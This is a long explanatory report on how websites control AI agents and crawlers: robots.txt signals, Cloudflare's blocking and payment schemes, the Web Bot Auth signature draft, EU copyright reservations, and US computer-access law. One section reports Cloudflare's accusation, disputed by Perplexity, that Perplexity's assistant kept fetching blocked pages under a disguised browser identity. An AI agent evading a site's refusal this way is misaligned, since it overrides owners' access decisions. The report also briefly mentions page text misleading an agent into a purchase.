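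The site uses "ai-input=no" in Cloudflare's "Content-Signal" line to ask a chatbot not to use the page for its answer. This request appears nowhere else in the robots.txt file, so a fetcher that reads only the IETF's format will miss it.

Under that heading, "Disallow: /" applies only to training, although the last two lines look like a ban on fetching. The fetcher can load the page and answer the question without violating them.

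### Google's search opt-out in the UK

One regulator, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has required Google to give sites control over the use of their content in AI answers. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for the company's conduct, and in January 2026 it opened a consultation on such rules. Search Engine Journal notes that Google said the same day that it was "exploring" an opt-out and by March was "developing" one. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that the CMA had imposed a binding requirement by June. According to ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, a summary of press coverage, Google must let publishers withhold content from AI search features and from training without losing rank, and must offer control over individual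 pages by March 2027.

In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced that it had begun testing a control that month with some UK site owners and planned to extend it worldwide. The control is in Search Console, Google's dashboard for websites. A site that opts out no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google can't use its pages as input for the answers there. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, opting out doesn't affect ranking elsewhere in Search or the use of pages for training, which owners still need Google-Extended to control.

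Owners can't easily tell what they would lose by opting out. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's new reports show how often a site appears in AI features but not how often anyone clicks, although the CMA's notes on the requirement call for click data. The control also works only inside Google, because it is a setting in a private account that other companies' agents can't read. It covers search features but not browser agents such as Google-Agent.

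### Where a statement has legal force

Keller and Thomson leave the legal effect of a preference to whatever law applies, and in the European Union that effect can be considerable. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that produces information), unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. For material online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as the example of a proper reservation. If a publisher makes such a reservation, a company that wants to mine the pages needs permission or another exception. Research organisations have a separate exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

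The EU's AI Act builds on this by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for such models sets out what that involves. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other machine-readable formats that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. The code is voluntary, though Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed. The IETF's slow process therefore has some practical importance, since a finished standard would be much easier to bring under the code than one engineer's draft.

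Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. In a case over a photograph in a training dataset, the photo agency's website had prohibited automated downloads in a sentence of ordinary English. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that such a sentence might count as machine-readable, because software can now understand it. The appeal court held in December 2025 that the sentence had not been machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when the photograph was downloaded. On that reasoning, the same sentence could well count today, and the operator of an agent built on a language model would have difficulty arguing that its software can't understand it.

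A 2024 court case in Amsterdam illustrates the problem with blocking bots by name. The publisher DPG Media had disallowed several AI bots and sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service whose bot wasn't on the list. The court found that DPG had not validly reserved its rights against HowardsHome. A statement about uses would apply to every visitor, but only for the uses it mentions. HowardsHome was collecting news, so refusing AI training might not have helped DPG either. Cloudflare tries to avoid this gap by declaring in its Content Signals text that any restriction made with the signals is a reservation under Article 4, which would include "ai-input=no".

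### An agent that reads once and keeps nothing

Most of these measures were written for stored copies. The four companies' October commitments concern training, and the EU code's commitment on crawlers applies when a company compiles data for mining and model training. An agent that loads a page, finds the price and discards the text is not training a model or compiling such data. Training preferences would apply again if the operator later trained on the conversation, as the participants in April agreed.

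The EU reservation might reach such an agent, since comparing prices across ten pages is plausibly automated analysis. But a reservation only removes the permission that Article 4 gives, and the agent may not need that permission. EU law separately permits temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. In 2014 the EU's highest court decided that this exception covers the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache while someone reads a website. An agent in the user's own browser could reasonably claim the same exception. The claim is weaker for a fetcher on the operator's servers, especially one that keeps a copy for days, as Claude did in TollBit's tests.

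The signals "ai-input=no" and its equivalent in RSL apply most directly to a one-time reading, but both depend on the operator choosing to look for them. A browser agent on the user's computer is even less likely to look, because it works from a page the browser has already loaded, much as a person would. An owner who objects to the reading itself therefore has to stop the agent from getting the page.

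## How do publishers block agents, and what does blocking achieve?

A line in robots.txt works only if the visitor follows it, but a server can withhold the page. Many publishers leave this to a delivery network such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly, which receives requests before the site's own server does. When an agent requests the stroller comparison, the network checks the sender against rules the publisher has chosen and forwards the request only if they allow it.

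The most direct way to block an agent is to return an error code instead of the page. The network can also give the visitor a test that people pass more easily than programs do. It can limit how many pages a visitor loads per minute, which hampers a crawler far more than a fetcher loading one page. A publisher can require a login, which keeps out a fetcher with no account but admits a browser agent working inside a subscriber's session. Or the server can request payment with response code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but few sites used before AI crawlers.

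Unless the publisher applies these measures to every reader, the network has to identify which visitors are agents. A fetcher that uses its real name and a published address is easy to stop. An agent in the user's own browser is much harder to stop, as the *FP-Agent* case study showed. Blocking therefore mostly affects agents whose operators identify them.

### Search, Agent and Training

Cloudflare has let its customers block AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026). A year later it announced it would block them by default unless their operators paid. But a single switch for "AI" suits few businesses. A furniture shop may want chatbots to draw on its whole catalogue, while a review site may want only search traffic.

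On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare replaced the switch with separate controls for Search, Agent and Training, the classes that Lee and Becker use to sort AI visitors. For each class, site owners can allow visits, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages where Cloudflare detects ads. The controls are also available on the free plan. Lee and Becker say that owners who admit Search visitors should expect readers or some other compensation in return.

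Cloudflare also changed how it treats bots with "Verified" status, which it gives to those whose operators identify them honestly and don't abuse their access. These bots used to get in by default, but now they get in only if the site also allows their class. Unverified bots are still blocked by default.

The more contentious part was a set of defaults due on September 15. On domains new to its network, Cloudflare would block Agent and Training visitors from pages with ads and continue to allow Search. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page, so Cloudflare should keep away bots that might replace that person's visit. This makes sense for the stroller review site, but less for a shop that runs ads beside its products, because the default would turn away agents sent to buy them.

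Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers*, reports that after a trial period Cloudflare planned to extend the defaults for new domains to existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings.

Crawlers with more than one purpose would have to follow the strictest rule that applied to them. Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot all gather pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked these three crawlers and could have dropped out of search results. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he hoped the change would push such companies to use separate crawlers for each purpose. Publishers had little power to demand this themselves. The UK's competition regulator, as quoted by Cloudflare, found that they had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their sites for search.

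### What took effect on September 15

Cloudflare retreated from most of this plan before the date arrived. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal report that Cloudflare was already blocking Google's crawler on some sites, although its training block was supposed to exempt that crawler at the time. On August 21, *Say it once* (Lee, 2026) announced new defaults for new customers. Those who say during sign-up that they earn money from ads start with a setting that disallows training, and all others start with no blocks.

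That removed the default block on agents for most new sites. The default for new ad-funded sites is less clear, because Lee mentions only the default for training. Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, updated six days later, still described the July plan, under which Cloudflare would block agents on pages with ads.

The September change mainly concerned training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes four settings, which treat a training-only crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot differently from Googlebot.

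| Training setting | GPTBot | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gets the page | Gets the page |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Gets the page for search; robots.txt asks Google not to train on it |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, including for search |

About 17% of sites on Cloudflare had been blocking training, and Cloudflare converted those blocks to the "Disallow" setting. Fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers. Neither figure measures how many sites refuse agents.

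Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot keep their access because Cloudflare has labelled them "Accountable". In August, Lee had set four conditions for crawlers that combine search and training. The operator must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reported two days later that no major operator provided the page-by-page report. Microsoft doesn't plan to read the no-training rule until early 2027, so Cloudflare seems to have given Bingbot the label based on a promise.

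The outcome is awkward for Cloudflare's argument that AI companies should run separate training crawlers. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do, and Cloudflare now blocks those crawlers from sites that disallow training. Google, Apple and Microsoft don't separate training from their other crawling, and they still receive every page, with a request not to train on it. If all three keep their word, the publisher's pages stay out of training either way. But the publisher has to trust them, and network blocking was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

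### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of continuing to fetch pages from sites that had refused it. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their content after they disallowed its two named programs in robots.txt and blocked them at the network level. To test this, Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots, and asked Perplexity's assistant about the domains. The assistant returned details from their pages.

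Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's named programs, further requests arrived from a program that identified itself as an ordinary browser. It estimated that its network received three to six million of these requests a day. When Cloudflare blocked them too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other sites. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared requests. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped, but four months later OpenAI narrowed its promise about ChatGPT-User.

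A Perplexity spokesperson called the accusation a sales pitch. In a longer reply, the company argued that its assistant loads a page because a user has asked about it, much as a browser would, and doesn't keep the page for training. It also said Cloudflare had confused Perplexity with BrowserBase, which runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

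If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate of the volume is far too high, since 45,000 is at most 1.5% of it. Both companies' traffic figures come from their own records. Perplexity's claim about BrowserBase wouldn't explain how the contents of the unlisted test sites reached its answers. The comparison with browsers is a better defence there, because Cloudflare's questions named the sites, and the case for ignoring robots.txt is strongest when the user has chosen the page. But that argument covers only robots.txt and doesn't justify a program returning under another name after the server has turned it away, which was the more serious part of the accusation.

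### Blocked sites in AI answers

Even a perfect block only stops an agent from visiting the page, and the agent may still get the content in other ways. Its model may have trained on the page before the owner blocked anything, or its operator may hold a copy in a search index. The publisher may also have licensed the article to another site that allows agents, or a rival may have summarised it.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found in March 2025 that Perplexity's paid version correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had disallowed its crawlers. The center's researchers had given eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. A correct answer doesn't show that Perplexity fetched the article from the publisher. The blocks were in robots.txt, so the test didn't measure how well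 network blocking works. PPC Land also reports an analysis in which blocking AI crawlers didn't reliably remove sites from collections of AI citations.

A publisher can stop an operator from using copies it already has only with the operator's help. Microsoft's separate setting for grounding is one control of this kind that an operator can provide. According to *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* (Deutscher, 2026), the setting will also cover other companies' AI tools that rely on Microsoft's technology, and OpenAI plans something similar.

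Agents that can't open one page usually try another. If the stroller review site blocks ChatGPT-User, the parent still gets an answer, perhaps from a manufacturer's marketing page. The replacement could easily be worse, because reliable sites block AI more often. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that 60% of the reputable news sites they examined disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites (*Is Misinformation More Open?*, 2025). Each publisher may have good reasons to block, but together they could leave agents with poorer material.

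### Does blocking cost a publisher readers?

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School. They compared changes in traffic at news publishers that had used robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers with changes at publishers that hadn't. PPC Land reports that, in the version posted in April 2026, publishers that blocked crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

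A site that blocks bots will record fewer visits even if it loses no human visitors. Zhao and Berman therefore also used data from a panel of people who let a research firm record their browsing. Visits fell in the panel data too, so at least some of the lost visitors were human.

The comparison group accounts for trends that affect all news sites, such as a quiet month or a change in Google's results, but it accounts less well for differences in why publishers block. A publisher might disallow AI crawlers because its traffic is already falling, or while it is adding a paywall, and either would make blocking look more harmful than it is. The estimate also differs between versions. The first, from December 2025, put the loss for large publishers at 23% of total traffic and 14% of human traffic. The periods and measures differ, but the gap between versions is big enough to make any single figure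 doubtful.

It's also hard to see how blocking would drive away so many people so quickly. If a publisher lost only the readers chatbots had been sending, its traffic would fall by no more than the chatbots' share, which most estimates put at a percent or two. People who see a publisher cited in AI answers may later visit it directly, but the traffic data can't establish that.

Zhao and Berman measured the blocking of crawlers, most of which collect pages for training or search. They didn't study agents, and their result doesn't easily apply to them. An agent's visit is closer than a crawler's to the moment when a chatbot recommends a link, so blocking agents could lose a publisher more readers. It could also lose almost none, if the agents' users were never going to click. A shop's loss would be more direct, because an agent that can't open a product page can't buy the product.

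### Charging for access

Publishers complain that AI companies take their pages and send back few readers. Cloudflare's figures range from 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per referred visitor, depending on the operator. Blocking stops the crawls but doesn't bring readers back, so many publishers see it mainly as a way to get paid.

Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. Site owners set a price per request, and Cloudflare handled the payments. Crawlers that had agreed to pay received the page, while other crawlers got a "Payment Required" code with the price.

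A price per request is a poor measure of what content is worth. Cloudflare found that more than half of AI crawler traffic goes to fetching pages that haven't changed, and an operator paying per request would have been charged again for each one. An operator that stored the stroller comparison, however, could pay for it once and use it in a thousand answers.

In July 2026, Cloudflare replaced charges per crawl with Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when an AI service uses their content. Lagonsin describes two early versions. Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, will pay when a publisher's page appears in its results, and will report the queries, citations and rankings involved. You.com's agents will be able to buy individual pieces of premium content when a task requires them. The You.com version suits agents better because each payment covers one reading for one purpose. With Ceramic.ai, publishers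 must rely on the company to count uses they can't see.

Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the year to July 2026, but few of the sums are public. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In August 2025, Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers in its Comet Plus subscription scheme, which pays for visits by agents as well as by people. Such deals are mostly open to publishers large enough to negotiate or be invited. A small review site is more likely to depend on an automatic system like Cloudflare's, and there is little public evidence yet of what those systems pay.

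### Costs to everyone else

Blocks aimed at AI companies also affect archives and researchers. Some sites restrict the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine preserves copies of web pages, because an AI company that can't get an article from its publisher might find it there. Reddit began limiting the Archive's access for this reason in August 2025, and Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that *The New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and *The Guardian* was restricting its access. Pages that the Archive misses now may be gone when a historian or a court needs them. Researchers have a similar problem with Common Crawl, a non-profit whose collection of web pages is used for academic work as well as AI training, because many sites disallow its bot.

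Some disabled people may come to depend on browser agents. Someone who can't use a mouse, or whose screen reader can't read a badly built checkout, could have an agent fill in the form. The server can't distinguish this visit from any other agent's, so a site that blocks the Agent class blocks it too. Visual puzzles have shut out blind users for decades, and a challenge that also stops their agents would remove one of the few ways around a badly designed page. Nobody knows how many people use agents this way, and a site owner who blocks the whole class can't find out from the server's logs.

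Delivery networks also have much power over these decisions. Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network as "a deterrent with teeth". Customers can change their settings, but many never will, so the defaults amount to a policy for a large part of the web. In September 2025, Cloudflare said that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt to refuse training. The following July, it added a preference to all these files that accepts indexing, excerpts and links, but not summaries. Owners who had only meant to refuse training now also appeared to object to chatbots summarising their pages, and many probably never noticed.

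Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, sells the tools that block the rest, and runs a payment system that becomes more attractive when blocking is common. But a single publisher could hardly have negotiated with Google over how it uses the pages it crawls. The dispute over mixed-purpose crawlers ended when three of the world's largest companies agreed terms with Cloudflare. It had that leverage because millions of sites share its network, though the owners of those sites had no vote on the terms.

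New operators have the least leverage. Google keeps its access because publishers depend on its search traffic, and Cloudflare estimates that the largest search engine can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. A start-up with a few hundred users has no comparable traffic to offer, and sites using Cloudflare's standard bot protection will block its agent by default until it is verified. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. A person who runs an agent on a home computer may have no company to vouch for it and may not want every site to know whose it is.

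## How can an agent prove who runs it?

A site that blocks most agents and admits a few needs to know that a request in ChatGPT's name really comes from ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signed requests, is meant to provide that assurance. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters agents, and Major for Google, which runs them. The IETF approved their text as a working-group document on September 1, but it is still a draft and may change.

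### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fall short

A user-agent string is easy to copy, and it often has another purpose, as Meunier and Major point out. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, may have to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, so it needs another way to tell the site that it is an agent. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison looked at a request from ChatGPT's agent and found that its user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome, while chatgpt.com appeared only in the signature lines. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in MIT's catalogue of agents, the AI Agent Index, also treats the signature as the more stable sign of identity.

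Network addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent their servers from cloud companies. The cloud company publishes the addresses as its own, and the operator publishes the same addresses as its agent's. Little connects the operator's list to the business using the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

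A shared secret is a string, like a password, that the agent sends with each request. This can work between two partners. But an agent that might visit any site would have to agree on a secret with every site beforehand, and replacing a secret gets harder as more sites hold it.

### Reading a signed request

Under Web Bot Auth, the operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address, normally a fixed path on its own domain. The agent then adds three lines to each request, called "Signature", "Signature-Input" and "Signature-Agent". Meunier and Major give this example:

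| Part of the request | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /path/to/resource | The page the agent wants |
| Host | origin.example.com | The site it is visiting |
| Signature | abc== | A stand-in for the signature itself |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The signature covers the site's domain and the address of the agent's keys |
| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
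| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | Time after which the signature is no longer valid |
| Signature-Input: keyid | ba3e64== | A stand-in for the fingerprint of the key that checks the signature |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The protocol in use |
| Signature-Agent | https://signer.example.com | The domain where the operator publishes its keys |

All three added lines also carry the label "sig", which shows that they belong together if a request has more than one signature. The example signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or about three hours. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The agent signs the creation and expiry times along with the other parts, so nobody can extend a signature's validity afterwards.

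The site, or the delivery network in front of it, fetches the list of keys from the domain given in "Signature-Agent". It uses the key that matches the fingerprint to check the signature, and stores the list so the agent's later requests don't need another fetch. If the operator's server is down and the site has no stored key, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as "unverified" rather than as genuine or forged.

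### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. If the address is on chatgpt.com, the stroller shop can conclude that the request came from OpenAI's systems, because it already knows that OpenAI owns that domain. It learns much less from a domain it has never seen. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorized.

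Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures with it. An operator whose address gets blocked can start again at another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. An agent can prove that it is the same agent as last week, or that it belongs to a certain domain, but the site has to find out some other way who runs the domain.

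The signature doesn't identify the user either. It is equally valid whether the parent approved the purchase or text on some page misled the agent into making it, so the stroller shop can't use it to tell which happened.

At a working-group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised a risk of impersonation because anyone can host another operator's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Someone who did this couldn't sign requests with the key, but might try to register it with a delivery network as their own. Meunier and Major tell sites to check each key together with the address it came from. They also recommend that operators sign the list of keys to show that they hold the matching private keys.

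### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who sees a signed request can copy its signature. Meunier and Major acknowledge that if a signature covers only the site's domain and the address of the keys, as in their example, it would remain valid on any other request to the same site until it expires. That request could fetch a different page or submit a form. Encryption hides the signature from outsiders, so the main risk probably comes from a company that handles the request along the way, or from leaked logs.

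Operators can reduce the risk by signing more of the request and making the signature expire sooner. The signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison examined covered one page and one type of request, and lasted an hour. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* recommends short expiry periods and says a minute is often enough. It also recommends adding a nonce, a value that lets a site detect a reused signature, but Cloudflare doesn't yet check nonces, so its protection against copying depends on the expiry time.

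Even a narrow signature normally leaves out the body of a request, which contains whatever the agent is submitting. An operator can cover the body by adding and signing a digest (a short fingerprint of the content). Meunier and Major don't require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages. But if the agent submits the stroller order without a signed digest, the signature doesn't cover the quantity or the delivery address, and the shop shouldn't treat the signature as proof of what the agent ordered.

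A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but a site will accept it until the site's stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to 24 hours in the draft's sample list.

### Who signs, and who checks

According to its changelog, Google published instructions on May 4, 2026 for checking its signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the address agent.bot.goog, so an unsigned request may still be genuine. It advises site owners to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings. For sites where speed matters, Google suggests sending the page before checking the signature, then penalising the sender's future requests if the check fails. This avoids a delay, but an impostor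 still gets the first page.

OpenAI signs requests from the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work as chatgpt.com. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, four companies that filter or host web traffic (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) verify these signatures automatically. Vercel's customers have nothing to configure, but customers of the other three may still need to allow the verified traffic, and OpenAI gives them steps for doing so. All four companies list the Cloud browser under the existing entry for ChatGPT's agent, so a site's rule for that entry covers both. At launch, the Cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, the actions for which a shop would most want to know who runs an agent.

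The companies don't yet agree on the format. The adopted draft requires agents to put a label before the address in "Signature-Agent", as in the example above, and Google does so. But according to Cloudflare's documentation, last updated five days before the IETF adopted the draft, its system accepts only an older form without the label. If both companies' pages are accurate, Cloudflare can't verify Google-Agent by its signature and has to rely on other methods. OpenAI's instructions show the older form, which sites may accept under the draft but don't have to.

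OpenAI and Google are signing requests from browsers that run on their own servers, where they can keep the private key secret. Signing is harder for Comet and the Claude extension, which run on users' computers, because a key shipped to every user wouldn't stay secret for long. The operator's server could sign each request instead, but the browser would then have to tell the operator which site it was about to visit.

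### Would signatures create gatekeepers?

EFF, the civil-liberties group that supports Perplexity against Amazon, objected to Web Bot Auth in June 2026. It agrees with the working group's aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them. But it expects sites to use signatures to block anyone they wish, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admit only preapproved, signed bots, they can charge for access, and researchers, archivists and start-ups may be unable to pay.

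Signatures make it easier for websites to discriminate against particular agents. A shop that dislikes price comparison could single out an agent that sends its customers elsewhere. Meunier and Major include "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol, so the shop could presumably also show that agent a higher price.

Signatures could help small operators. Publishing a key takes a domain name and some software, which is much cheaper than buying a block of IP addresses. A little-known agent that behaves well can also build a record under its own domain name, instead of inheriting the reputation of whoever last rented its server.

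A site that refused every unsigned request would lose its human readers, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature isn't evidence that the sender is automated or is evading anything. A site that wants to exclude unsigned agents still has to detect them by other means, so signing can put an honest operator at a disadvantage.

The working group discussed gatekeeping from the start. IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* (2025), the minutes of its founding meeting, records a presentation in which Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare listed avoiding choke points, "both for authorization and business decisions", as an aim. An early version of the charter, *DRAFT Charter*, said the design should not introduce any new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, has softer wording. Under it, the group is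 to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to produce guidance that addresses the effects on the openness of the web. That guidance was due in August 2026, but the group's page lists no document for it.

The protocol fits the approved wording well, because no central authority issues identities and a site can check the signature of an operator it has never dealt with. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a "card" describing each agent, its purpose and whom to contact, and that anyone be allowed to host a list of these cards.

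Cloudflare makes business decisions of the kind Nottingham mentioned. It requires operators to register their keys and pass a review before it will count their signatures. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an approved bot must also obey robots.txt, and its operator can identify it with a published address list instead of a signature. A start-up could therefore follow the IETF's draft fully and still lack Verified status. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* warned in 2025 that Cloudflare's control of its block list could produce conflicts of interest as the company moved into AI. Web Bot Auth neither creates nor reduces that control.

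### Proving good standing without giving a name

Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to stay anonymous. They also advise against tying keys to individuals, because sites could use them to track people. ChatGPT's users have some protection, since they all share OpenAI's signature. But a person who runs an agent at home under their own domain shares a signature with no one, so each signed request points back to them. This problem appears in one of the draft's own examples, where the agent of a user called Alice signs as agent.alice.example.

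*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the operator first registers with an "anchor". This is an organisation that vets operators against a published policy, for example by checking that they are registered companies or charging them $100. The anchor gives the agent an endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. It then receives a credential that is good for a limited number of requests. The site can tell which anchor vetted the agent and can cap its requests, but the credential doesn't identify the agent or link its visits.

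The draft acknowledges that this design would prevent sites from keeping lists of individual bots to allow or refuse, or auditing what a particular bot had done. If registration is cheap, one operator could collect several credentials and exceed the limit. The draft is at an early stage and, by its own account, has not had significant security analysis.

Rescorla and Barnes warn that if signatures are tied to identity, a site could single out an agent that serves the public interest in a way the site dislikes. Anonymous credentials would prevent that, but an anchor could still refuse to register an operator, and sites could accept only the anchors with the strictest policies. Rescorla and Barnes think the system would be simplest for bots if there were only a few anchors, and suggest that a large delivery network might run its own. If Cloudflare did so, it could end up deciding which agents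 to admit much as it does now, although it would find it harder to exclude an agent from one customer's site while admitting it to the rest.

The working group has taken the idea seriously, giving the signature draft and the anonymous alternative 40 minutes each on its July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026). Cloudflare is also working with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on Private Access Control Tokens, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. These tokens are meant to show that a visitor is either a human or an authorised bot, without revealing which.

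### When one company's agent uses another's browser

The company that signs a request isn't always the one that decided to make it. Suppose a parent shops for a stroller with a start-up's agent, which runs on browsers rented from Cloudflare. Cloudflare signs the agent's requests, and the signature proves to the shop that they came from Cloudflare's hosted browsers, but it doesn't identify the start-up or the parent. A shop that relies on the signature alone can only admit or block everyone who rents a browser from Cloudflare.

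Signatures would have had the same limitation in Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity over BrowserBase's traffic. Signatures from BrowserBase could have shown which requests came through its browsers, but not which customers sent them.

Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive trust". Lee and Becker give the example of a site owner who trusts the payments company Stripe but not everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project. Cloudflare now labels a verified bot "Direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, and "Intermediary" if many different users can. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists ChatGPT's agent as "Intermediary". The shop can tell from this label that other people are involved, but not who they are.

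Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future document, though they allow a request to carry several signatures. In their example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds a second signature that also covers the first. The site can check both signatures to confirm that the browser forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent. Meunier and Major point out that this doesn't prove the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

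Cloudflare's experimental answer is to name the operator in "Forwarded", an existing line that intermediaries can add to a request to pass on information about its origin:

```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
```

The intermediary declares that it acts for OpenAI, and that OpenAI will only index the page, quote excerpts and link back. A site owner's rule about OpenAI could then apply whether OpenAI visits directly or through several other companies.

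On its own, a line containing "openai" is as easy to copy as a user-agent string, so it is only as reliable as the company that adds it. Cloudflare intends the line for intermediaries it trusts, so Cloudflare again chooses them. An intermediary could include the line in its own signature, but this would prove only that the intermediary wrote "openai". The site would also need OpenAI's signature as proof that OpenAI was involved.

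Cloudflare's pages also differ on whom the line should name. *Web Bot Auth* describes passing on the operator's identity, while *Verified bots* refers to information about the end user. These could be the same party for the start-up with rented browsers, since it is the user of Cloudflare's service. But when a parent uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is the operator and the parent is the end user. If the line named the parent, every shop the agent visited could track that parent, but if it named only OpenAI, the shop would still have no evidence that the parent wanted the stroller.

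## Does an agent break computer-access law when it enters a site?

If an agent keeps returning to a site that has refused it, the site's owner may sue. In the United States, one basis for the suit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against breaking into computers. It is mainly a criminal statute, but it also allows people harmed by a break-in to sue.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA in November 2025 because the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's browser, shops in customers' Amazon accounts. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and eight other western states, decided that Amazon would probably lose that claim. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had considered how the act applies to AI agents before. The decision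 depends on a detail of Comet's design, so it protects some agents much better than others.

### What a site owner has to prove

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists the elements of a civil claim. The site owner must show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorization to do so, or went beyond it,
3. obtained information as a result,
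4. obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet, and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon's claimed losses include the cost of tracing Comet's activity and developing ways to block it. A claim that succeeds on everything else can still fail if the loss is below the $5,000 threshold. In 2024, a jury found against Booking.com over access to Ryanair's ticketing site, but the verdict didn't stand because Ryanair's loss fell short of the threshold (Schwarz, *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*).

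Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the parties in CFAA cases rarely disputed who had accessed the computer and argued instead about whether that person was authorized. With an agent, the user sets the task, the operator's model chooses the clicks, and a browser on the user's or operator's computer carries them out. A court therefore has to decide whose access this is before it can decide whether it was authorized.

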